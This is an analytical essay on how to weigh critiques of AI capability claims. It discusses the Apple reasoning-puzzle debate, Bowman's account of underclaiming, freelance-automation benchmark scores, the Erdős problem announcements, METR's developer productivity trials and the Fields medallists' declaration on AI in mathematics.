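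Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that independent errors fit the data poorly. They gave three reasoning models about 200,000 prompts covering eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list. In their account, small inaccuracies in how a model attends to earlier text build up as the task gets longer, and the model makes a mistake when the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, r for the amount of noise and q for how many kinds of wrong answer are plausible. If q is 2, it simplifies to

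accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where c is the length of the task. Suppose that a model solves half of all seven-disk puzzles and that c is the number of moves. The formula then predicts 94% with six disks and 16% with eight. Independent errors would give 71% and 25%. So accuracy can stay high and then drop sharply without any sudden change in how the model works.

Raju and Netrapalli offer this as an alternative to Apple's "collapse of reasoning". It fitted most of their tasks well but failed completely on one, and a good fit doesn't prove that the mechanism is right. (Netrapalli works at Google DeepMind, which made two of the three models.)

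Shojaee and colleagues at Apple responded to a related objection, that models fail on long answers because they choose each word partly at random. When the researchers turned off the randomness in DeepSeek-R1, its accuracy collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. This is good evidence against unlucky word choices as the main cause. It doesn't rule out accumulated errors, because a model still makes errors without the randomness.

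If errors are the problem, correcting them should help, and it does. In Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, a system called MAKER completed a Tower of Hanoi task of more than a million moves without a mistake. It gave each move to a fresh copy of a fairly small model, discarded answers that showed signs of trouble, and kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and there is one wrong alternative, the vote picks the right move with probability

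1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If a model's answers are each 99% accurate, and it is sampled on each move until one answer leads by three votes, it has a 34% chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves of a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle right. Requiring a lead of four votes raises that chance to 99%.

This shows that a system built from language models can carry out a very long procedure exactly, but not that one model can do so unaided. Meyerson and colleagues also took the division of the task into steps as given, so their result provides little evidence about planning. *LEAD* (2026), which used Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, likewise concluded that breaking up the task is necessary for doing long tasks reliably, and cited recent studies that attribute failures more often to execution than to planning.

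### The impossible crossings

Lawsen's best objection was that Apple tested models on some River Crossing puzzles that cannot be solved. Apple used a three-seat boat for all the larger puzzles, but six or more pairs cannot cross in a three-seat boat without breaking the rules. The marking program counted every attempt at these puzzles as a failure, and would have failed even a model that correctly replied "this is impossible".

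The objection is correct and invalidates those results. Apple dropped them from the revised paper, explaining that the nature of the puzzle changes when the boat needs four seats. Apple thereby indirectly admitted that the old versions had no solution.

Many people who repeated the objection left out that the models had already failed on puzzles that do have solutions. In River Crossing, the models mostly collapsed at three pairs, which takes 11 crossings, and Claude typically went wrong by about the fourth. In Checkers Jumping, they collapsed at four checkers of each colour, which takes 24 moves. These answers are far too short to hit an output limit. A low error rate per move can't explain the failures either, because a model would have to get about one move in four wrong for its success rate on an 11-move puzzle to fall to 5%. The failures on these short puzzles are the strongest part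 of Apple's evidence, even though most of the argument was about Tower of Hanoi.

However, they were not true of every language model. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable crossing puzzles, ten times each. It handled the two-seat puzzles easily and had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a three-seat boat, where very few sequences of crossings work. A claim about the limits of reasoning models in general should have held for another model from the same period.

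Gemini also took 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat. This is easier than Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggested when they described it as a task that "would challenge even human solvers". With four seats, one pair can ferry the other pairs across in turn, so nobody is separated from their own agent. The whole solution repeats this step and takes 197 crossings. The result is still useful because it shows that the model could produce nearly 200 correct moves in a row when the pattern was simple.

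A smaller objection concerns Blocks World. Lawsen quotes a prompt that asked for the minimum number of moves, although Apple accepted any valid solution. Finding the shortest solution is much harder than finding a valid one. The revised paper prints a prompt without the word "minimum". Nobody has measured how much difference the wording made.

### Whether writing a program counts

Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. He reported "very high accuracy" but said he had run too few trials for a proper statistical test.

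Marcus replied that programs for Tower of Hanoi are all over the web, so a model can reproduce one without understanding the puzzle. Both he and Apple compared a model that does this to a student who uses software in an exam meant to test integration by hand. The comparison is reasonable if the claim is about what a model can do unaided, but not if it is about what AI systems can do, because people who need a long calculation normally give the system a computer. A critic who says that "AI can't solve Tower of Hanoi" needs to say which claim they mean.

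In Apple's Tower of Hanoi experiment, putting the method in the prompt didn't help, perhaps because the models could already produce it themselves. Mirzadeh told Marcus that this experiment showed the models' process was "not logical and intelligent". A simpler reading is that the models had the right method but couldn't carry it out accurately for long enough.

To show that the result wasn't peculiar to a famous puzzle, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple repeated the experiment with Checkers Jumping and wrote that the model again "only needs to execute the prescribed steps". That isn't accurate, because the instructions they printed tell the model to try possible moves and backtrack from dead ends. The model still has to search for the solution, which can take many more steps than the solution itself. The Checkers result therefore adds much less support than they suggested.

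### The joke that people took seriously

Lawsen later said he had meant the rebuttal as a joke. Claude did most of the writing, and Lawsen wanted to list it as first author, but the preprint server's rules did not allow this. The Decoder reported that he was surprised by how many people took the paper seriously and found its spread "kind of scary". Kellogg (2025) writes in *Bluesky Thread* that Lawsen realised he had "messed up" when a researcher told him that conferences regularly receive submissions of about this quality.

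By then, others had presented it as a serious refutation. The technology site Fudzilla, for example, repeated its argument about output limits and reported that models had handled 15 disks "just fine", seven more than Apple said they could manage. But the models had written programs for 15 disks, whereas Apple had asked for the moves themselves.

In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper that people can't stop talking about*, Marcus called the rebuttal an "error-ridden joke" and said Apple still looked "basically correct". He was right about the errors, but the rebuttal's objection about the impossible crossings was valid, and none of his seven replies mentions it. People on both sides judged the whole rebuttal by only part of it, either accepting it for what it got right or dismissing it for its errors.

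### What survives of Apple's findings

Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, made a better case against Apple's broad conclusion. According to The Decoder, he argued against treating reasoning as something a system either has or lacks, with memorisation as the only alternative. People catch a ball using learned shortcuts, without solving equations. A model that explains the method for Tower of Hanoi and writes a program to carry it out, instead of listing 32,767 moves by hand, shows a useful kind of understanding. In his view, the important question is how well a model's strategies work on real tasks.

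Marcus's best reply is that users can't tell from easy tests when a model will fail. A model that succeeds with six disks gives "the illusion of mastery" and then fails with eight. He conceded that bigger models may do better, but nobody knows in advance how big a model needs to be. Chan's argument is not an answer to this objection, which a business should take seriously if it relies on a model for long, exact procedures.

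Marcus and Chan are mostly defending different claims. Marcus has good evidence that the models Apple tested could not be trusted to carry out long procedures unaided. Chan is right that this doesn't show the models could not reason. Shojaee and colleagues say that their puzzles cover "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks", which is hard to reconcile with a conclusion about fundamental barriers.

The narrower findings are better supported. Several leading reasoning models of early 2025 failed at Tower of Hanoi well below their output limits, failed at some puzzles with much shorter solutions, and wrote less reasoning as the puzzles became too hard for them. The explanation for each finding is still unsettled.

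No study seems to have rerun all four puzzles on the leading models of 2026, but there are partial comparisons from late 2025. *BeyondBench* (2025) found that most models with downloadable weights could solve Tower of Hanoi with three to five disks but failed completely with six or more. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured how many steps of looking up and adding numbers each model could do in one answer with at least 80% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. The task was different, so these figures don't translate directly into disks, but an 18-fold difference between models released in the same year suggests that Apple's collapse points were not a fixed limit on language models and are weak evidence about later systems.

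## Check whether the objection still applies to current systems

Apple's puzzle results describe reasoning models from early 2025. Someone who cites them in late 2026 to show that "AI can't follow a procedure" is making a new claim about systems Apple never tested.

Sound critiques often become mistaken ones when other writers generalize them. A researcher finds that a particular model fails a test, and another writer cites the finding as a present-tense claim about "language models". That claim may be true when it is published, then become false when a better model comes out.

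### Bowman's account of underclaiming

Bowman (2021) gave the first full account of this problem in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*. He called it underclaiming and thought much of it came from well-meaning attempts to resist hype.

His main example involves SQuAD, a test in which a system reads a passage and answers questions about it. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang wrote a program that added a misleading sentence to each passage. People could still answer the questions, but the scores of leading AI systems fell sharply. Newer systems coped better with the two altered versions of the test, as these scores out of 100 show:

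| System | Year | Original test | First altered version | Second altered version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

In two years the points lost on the altered versions fell by about half, from 61 to 31 on one and from 50 to 23 on the other. Yet Tal Linzen cited the 2017 result in an award-winning 2020 paper as evidence about "current deep learning systems", and other researchers made similar statements.

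The table supports Bowman on how large the weakness was more than on whether it still existed. XLNet still scored 20 points lower on the first altered version than on the original, so in 2019 a misleading sentence could still make a good system answer wrongly. Bowman's view that the best systems of 2021 would do better still was a reasonable extrapolation, but he knew of no results that tested it.

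Bowman then checked how old the models in critical papers were. He randomly sampled ten papers on pretrained language models from the analysis track of NAACL 2021, a major language processing conference. None analysed a model newer than summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, which came out in autumn 2018. The median gap between a model's release and the paper about it was nearly three years. Ten papers is a small sample, but when he looked at another conference later that year, the median gap was still two years.

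Some of this delay is justified, because careful analysis takes time and researchers often need an old model to confirm that they can reproduce an earlier effect. The delay causes problems when someone reading the literature compares the successes of the newest systems with the failures of systems two or three years older. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model that researchers could have analysed with the same methods, scored 96%.

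Bowman proposed that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the testers set out to trick that model or one like it. He deliberately asked for this only with failures. Developers try to keep a model's successes and fix its failures in the next generation, so reports of failure usually go out of date sooner than reports of success.

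Bowman also argued that underclaiming damages critics' credibility. A company that sees a system working has little reason to believe researchers who say it understands nothing, and may then ignore the same researchers when they correctly warn that the system is biased. This is plausible, though he offered no measurements of how companies react.

### How quickly a score can go out of date

A three-year delay matters even more now, because METR's time horizons have recently doubled about every four months. At that rate, they would double nine times in three years. But time horizons come mostly from software tasks, so a test of other work is also useful.

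*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design, video, audio and data analysis. Most came from professionals on the freelancing site Upwork, who supplied the client's brief, the input files and their own finished work. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the brief and the files and must produce everything the client asked for. Three people compare its work with the professional's and decide, by majority, whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

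The highest rate in October 2025 was 2.5%, by an agent called Manus. Many failures were crude. About 18% of the agents' submissions had corrupted or unusable files, and some videos ran for eight seconds when the brief called for eight minutes. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave new results in July 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gave another in November:

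| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects, if out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Sampling error can't explain this, because six successes in 240 attempts give a 95% interval of about 1% to 5%. Mowshowitz (2026) called the new model's gain on the index "large and important" in the review *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

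Better models caused only part of the increase. In 2025 the testers allowed each agent to spend up to $30 per project. By July 2026 the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised their drafts. The published scores don't show how much an older model would have gained from the same help, so readers can't work out from these scores alone how fast the models themselves improved. The statement that AI agents can complete only 2.5% of the projects is still outdated, because people can now use agents with both the better models and the better tools.

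Whether a critique still applies depends on its wording. "AI agents fail almost all freelance projects" was a fair summary in October 2025 and is now false, but changing "almost all" to "most" would make it true of this index, because 58.7% of Fable 5.2's attempts fell short.

A higher average doesn't show what AI can do in each kind of work either. In July the Center for AI Safety reported that AI still couldn't do some jobs that a skilled professional finishes quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game. Somebody asking in December whether AI can transcribe music needs a recent test of transcription, because the July report shows only that AI couldn't do it then.

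Even the people who run a test can leave outdated conclusions on display. In July 2026, Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard carried the heading "Absolute Automation is Near Zero" above a list of scores that began with 15.80. The text below the heading said that the finding dated from the launch, but a reader who copied only the heading would have spread a claim contradicted by the scores on the same page.

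Critics can find evidence of weakness in current systems. In November 2026, Hong tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). This result is far more relevant to current systems than the 2.5% figure, but it comes from a single employer, and the test will need to be repeated when new models appear.

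### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, which another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, tracks on a website. In October 2025 Mark Sellke of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", as Fortune (2025) reported. Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim, according to The Decoder.

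Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". "Open" on his website meant only that he knew of no solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems. Sellke's phrase was therefore accurate, but Weil's was not, and Weil deleted his post.

Bloom's objection refuted the claim that GPT-5 had produced ten new solutions, but not the smaller claim that it had done something useful by finding papers a specialist had missed. Some commentators went much further. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier" and that the model had regurgitated answers "as its own". By Bloom's account the model had found references, and it was OpenAI's staff who described the results as new. A badly described literature search is also very weak evidence about what the model could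 prove, and weaker evidence about what its successors could.

Within three months, in January 2026, GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system for writing formal proofs from the company Harmonic, produced a new solution to Erdős problem 728. The program Lean verified the proof, and mathematicians who searched for earlier solutions found similar results, but not that one. Google's agents had solved their seven open problems by August, and in November Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. The objection that "it only finds old papers" was correct about a different claim, but it doesn't apply to these results.

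Part of Bloom's objection still applies. Lean can't show whether the same proof was published in 1975, so each new claim still needs a literature search. After a company gets one announcement wrong, it is reasonable to check its next one more carefully, but the October mistake doesn't show what that check will find.

The later solutions don't vindicate Weil either. His ten examples in October didn't support the claim that AI can solve open Erdős problems, and the claim was true by January for reasons unrelated to those examples.

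### Which objections expire

How long an objection stays valid depends mainly on whether it concerns a system's performance, the design of a test, or what is possible in principle.

| Subject of the objection | Example | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| A system's performance | "The best agent completes 2.5% of freelance projects" | Until a better system takes the test |
| A test's design | "The projects involve no contact with the client" | As long as people use results from that test |
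| What is possible in principle | "A system trained only on text cannot learn meaning" | As long as its premises are true of the system under discussion |

An objection about performance should name the system and give the date. If it is more than a few months old, the reader should look for a newer result on the same test, then on a similar one. If neither exists, the old finding is still useful as a record of what an earlier system could do, but its age doesn't prove that current systems would succeed.

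An objection to a benchmark's design still applies when scores rise. In February 2026, the best published agent still completed less than 5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) pointed out that month that the tasks in the index and two similar tests were well defined and fairly self-contained. High scores would therefore not mean that AI could do a whole profession, and this objection is as sound at a score of 41.3% as it was at 2.5%. Mazeika and colleagues had acknowledged something similar, since they left out work that requires a team or conversations with a client.

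Some design flaws matter more as systems improve. The 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified mattered little when models solved 30% of the benchmark, but became a serious problem as models approached its ceiling of about 84%. The Remote Labor Index may have a similar weakness in its human judging. Mazeika and colleagues reported that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but two evaluators who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time, because they would both reject nearly everything. With a pass rate of 41%, random agreement would be only about 52%, so a new measurement of agreement would be much more informative. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex.

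An objection to a test's design can also count against a claim that models fail at something. Researchers sometimes build a test by having people write questions and keeping only those that a particular model gets wrong. Bowman pointed out that this model must then score zero, however capable it is, as long as it makes any mistakes. Where the right answer is partly a matter of judgment, you could build such a test on which a careful person would also score zero. Some researchers nevertheless cited scores from these tests as evidence that language models ignore negation. That inference was unsound in 2020 and remains unsound however much models improve, because the flaw is in how the tests were built.

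Arguments from principle don't depend on which systems exist, so we judge them by examining their premises. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system that learns only from the form of language can't learn meaning. Bowman found this convincing if "meaning" is the relation between language and something outside it. But on that definition, a program could translate perfectly, using a detailed internal model of the world, and still have no access to meaning. So the argument can't be used to predict how well a system will translate. Bowman also noticed researchers citing it to support a new way of training language models on text, although if the argument is right, no model could learn meaning from text alone.

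The premise that a system learns only from text has also become less true. Bowman wrote in 2021 that the argument didn't justify strong predictions about models trained on both language and images. Fable 5.2 can control a simulated robot from camera images, according to an Anthropic statement that Mowshowitz quotes. A defender of Bender and Koller might reply that images are only another kind of form, but that is a new argument and needs its own defence.

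Many objections mix these kinds. "The test was unfair because the doctors had no books" is about the test's design, and it still applies to the 20% that doctors scored in Microsoft's 2025 study. "Doctors with books would match the AI" is a prediction about performance, and it failed when Microsoft tested it 16 months later.

### Claims of success that expired

Bowman was right that successes usually last longer than failures, but some do expire. One happened within the Remote Labor Index itself. Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens both pieces of work and decides whether a client would accept the agent's. The researchers adjusted it until it passed about 3% of the work of four earlier models, in line with the 3.3% that people had passed. Then they tried it on newer models:

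| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models together | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it overstated the newer ones' success rates by a factor of two to three, partly because it couldn't use professional software well enough to inspect the work. For example, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that came from an image generator and didn't match its crude 3D model. Finding the mismatch required opening the 3D file. The calibration also relied on only about 32 successes (3.3% of four models' attempts at 240 projects).

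A defence against contamination can also go out of date. Microsoft's 56 held-out medical cases may well be in the training data of a model from late 2026, so a high score on them would no longer be evidence that the model hadn't memorised the answers. Companies also change the models behind their products, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 in 2023, when the model's March score for identifying primes was badly misleading by June.

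Other claims of success were wrong when they were made, though later progress can hide the error. Bowman cites a 2018 paper by Hany Hassan and colleagues that claimed machine translation had reached human parity. Later researchers found that this greatly overstated what the system had achieved. Evidence that a current system translates as well as a professional has to come from tests of that system.

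## Separate the result from what it is said to show

Some critics accept a result and object only to what people conclude from it. For example, they may agree that an AI system passed a bar exam but argue that its score shows little about legal work, because what lawyers do differs from answering exam questions. They could be right even if the score is real, so defending the score doesn't answer their objection.

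One way to recognise such an objection is to ask what the critic expects to happen to the score on new questions. A critic who alleges contamination expects it to fall, while one who says that an exam isn't legal practice expects it to stay the same but predicts that the system will do badly at something else, such as advising a client. Testing that prediction requires evidence about the other task, which running the exam again can't provide.

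Exams work fairly well for people because human abilities tend to go together. A law graduate who passes can probably also remember what a client said last week and notice when a question makes no sense, so the examiners don't need to test these abilities. An AI system might pass the exam and still be bad at either.

Every test differs from real work, so the objection "that isn't the real world" is always true and carries little weight by itself. A good critic says which difference matters and why, and disputes a conclusion that somebody has actually drawn.

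### Construct validity

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity to check whether a test of something nobody can observe directly, such as personality, really measures it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language model benchmarks. It describes a benchmark as a task and a scoring rule that together stand in for an ability, which it calls the phenomenon. In GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the scoring rule is that the answer must match the key exactly.

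A test is more likely to be valid if its tasks cover all the important parts of the ability and its scores predict how a system performs later or in realistic settings. Its scores should also agree with other tests of the same ability and not with tests of different abilities. If a "reasoning" test ranked models exactly as a general knowledge quiz did, it might be measuring knowledge.

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. Then 29 experts read those papers and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

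| What the experts looked for | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of the ability | 78.2% |
| Some argument or evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Margins of error or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Even where papers defined the ability, 47.8% of the definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". The choice of questions was another common weakness. Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics exam that bans calculators and therefore uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a good score on these questions wouldn't predict how a model handles larger numbers.

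The review is good evidence that researchers often neglect validity, but much weaker evidence against any particular benchmark. It mostly records what papers reported, and a test can measure an ability well even if its makers never argued that it does. The experts' judgments also varied, with agreement between two reviewers of the same paper averaging 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

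Bean and colleagues give a useful example. They consider GSM8k generally valid for measuring performance on school mathematics questions, but want more clarity when people extend its results to claims about "logical reasoning".

### METR's trial with experienced programmers

Programming shows how far a score can be from what people care about, because researchers have measured several of the stages in between. By early 2025, the best models could fix about half of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified on their own. That made it seem likely that they would make programmers faster.

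Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial for METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code.

The developers listed 246 real tasks that they wanted to do, which took two hours on average. For each task, they predicted how long it would take with and without AI. A random draw with even odds then decided whether they could use AI for it. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

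The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. For a task that took an hour without AI, they expected to need 46 minutes with it, believed afterwards that they had needed 48, and actually needed 71. Experts also expected AI to save time, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers 38%.

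Screen recordings suggest where the time went. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and check them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

### Which objections to the trial hold

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence for the other ten.

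The best-supported objection is about how far the result generalises. These developers knew their code extremely well, and AI slowed them more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were also unusually large and had strict standards, many of them unwritten. So the trial doesn't show that AI slows down a beginner, or an expert who is starting a new project. Becker and colleagues acknowledged this and warned readers not to overgeneralise. The objection defeats the general claim many people took from the study, that AI makes programmers slower, but doesn't challenge the finding that it slowed these programmers on these tasks.

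The objection that the developers used outdated AI fails because they mostly chose leading models of the time. An unfamiliar editor doesn't explain the slowdown either, since developers who used similar editors with and without AI were still 24% slower with it.

It is less clear whether the developers were simply bad at using AI. Only seven of the 16 (44%) had used Cursor before. They were slowed by a similar amount to the other nine, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. But seven people are far too few for a reliable comparison.

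A participant raised another problem in the LessWrong post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*. The developer had held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. This objection is sound, but the comparison is still fair for the tasks in the trial, because the coin toss came after the developers had chosen them. The trial may have missed the work that AI helps with most. The developer also thought it would be a mistake to cite the result even three months later.

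### What the follow-up found

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out the possibility that AI had no effect on the time taken.

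METR considered the data unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld tasks. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took.

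Most of these problems would hide the benefits of AI, so METR thinks its estimates are probably too low, though it is hard to say by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) adjusted for the missing tasks and developers, using assumptions chosen to favour a large effect, and estimated a speedup of about 20%.

Bowley (2026) pointed out in *METR's developer productivity research* that people were soon posting that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. That number came from ten people, and METR had said not to trust it. A sceptic would also be wrong to cite the same data as proof that AI still doesn't help.

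Asking people directly isn't a good substitute. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, workers estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work. The developers in the first trial were also sure that AI had helped them. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group surveyed.

### Code that passes the tests

In a real project, a change that passes SWE-bench's automatic tests would also have to be accepted by a maintainer, one of the people who look after the code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests.

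Maintainers can be strict with people too, so METR also gave them 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved 68% of those. METR's averages imply that they approved about 37% of the AI changes that had passed the tests. Dividing 37 by 68 to adjust for their strictness gives an approval rate of about 54%, so they would still have rejected a little under half of the passing AI changes. Measured over all the tasks, including those the models failed, the adjusted approval rate was about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score.

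Some rejections were for untidy code or ignoring a project's conventions. Others were more serious, because the change broke something else or didn't really fix the bug.

OpenAI's audit found that many SWE-bench tests reject correct work, while METR found that the tests accept work that maintainers would reject. Both can be true, since a test can require a particular function name without checking whether the code is readable. A critic who mentions only one of these flaws gives a one-sided picture of the benchmark.

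METR said it had not found a limit on what AI can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review, and better prompts might have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the rejection rate may be quite different for current models. The study is still good evidence that a 60% score on SWE-bench Verified didn't mean a model could resolve 60% of a project's bugs to its maintainers' satisfaction. The same question arises for METR's time-horizon tasks, because a program scores most of them.

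### Two measures of programmers' output

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how much AI helps.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company that set out in mid-2025 to double the number of accepted pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. They followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the number accepted per developer was 2.09 times its level before the target.

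*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Commits, which are saved changes to code, rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and 180% with agents that work autonomously. But according to MIT Sloan, where Demirer works, the number of projects rose by only 50% and the number of releases, or finished versions that users can install, by 30%. More new apps reached the app stores, but total downloads did not increase.

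The numbers differ because the researchers counted different things:

| Study | What it counted | Change with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Time to finish a task chosen in advance | 19% more |
| He and colleagues | Accepted code changes per developer | 109% more |
| Demirer and colleagues | Commits | 180% more |
| Demirer and colleagues | Releases | 30% more |
| Demirer and colleagues | Total use of apps | No increase |

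The studies also cover different people, tools and dates, so we shouldn't expect their percentages to match. Even within one study, the size of the increase can depend on the measure. Quartz (2026) reported that Demirer and colleagues found a 741% increase in lines of code and a 20% increase in releases.

Pull request counts can overstate how much work was done, because developers can split the same work into smaller pieces. Becker and colleagues avoided the measure for this reason, and the problem is a particular concern at a company that has made the count a target. However, Vaughan (2026), who summarised He and colleagues' study on a blog about coding tools, writes that the share of changes later undone held steady. This suggests that the extra changes weren't mostly junk, although developers undo only the mistakes they notice. Downloads can understate the work, because they depend on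 how many apps people want, and a well-made app can fail because its users already have one like it.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap between commits and releases by bottlenecks. Somebody still has to decide what to build, review the code and approve the release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In the formula economists usually use for this, if AI's contribution A and people's contribution H have equal weight, output is:

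Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If A rises by 180% and H stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even an unlimited increase in A would raise output by only 26%. The equal weights are just for illustration. The limit would be higher if people's part of the work mattered less, and it could also rise if AI took over some of that part. Vaughan reports that automated review had already overtaken human review at the company that He and colleagues studied.

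This is a reason to doubt that a company whose AI tools triple its coding activity will ship three times as much software, but not a reason to doubt that AI can write working code.

### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Three days later, Tao (2026) published a declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that he and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had signed. More than 7,000 people added their names within a week.

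In the opening sentence of their statement, 25 Fields medallists accept that language models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics". They object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, which is understanding. They also worry about credit for earlier work and about rushed announcements. Readers could easily take these objections for a rebuttal of the capability claim, and *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (Howlett, 2026) described the statement as mathematicians "pushing back".

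A statement about the goal of mathematics can't refute a statement about what AI can do. OpenAI's system solved the problem whether or not the signatories are right about that goal. Someone who cites the declaration to show that "AI can't really do mathematics" is using it against a claim that the declaration accepts.

An argument in Tao's *Math 2.0* (2026), a set of slides from October, bears on the broader claim that AI is advancing mathematics as a discipline. Tao argues that problem-solving was a largely accurate proxy for mathematicians' deeper goals while proofs were scarce, but is no longer one now that AI can produce them in large numbers. This is a point about construct validity. When a person solved a famous problem, the solution usually brought new ideas that others could learn from. If an AI system can produce a proof without such ideas, counting solved problems no longer measures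 how much understanding has grown.

Mathematicians disagree about the goal of mathematics. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, describes a spectrum of attitudes. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others, including Gowers, value understanding largely because it helps them solve problems. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that understanding and problem solving can't be separated, because people who lack understanding don't know which questions to ask. No benchmark could settle this disagreement, and an outsider doesn't need to settle it to judge whether a proof is correct.

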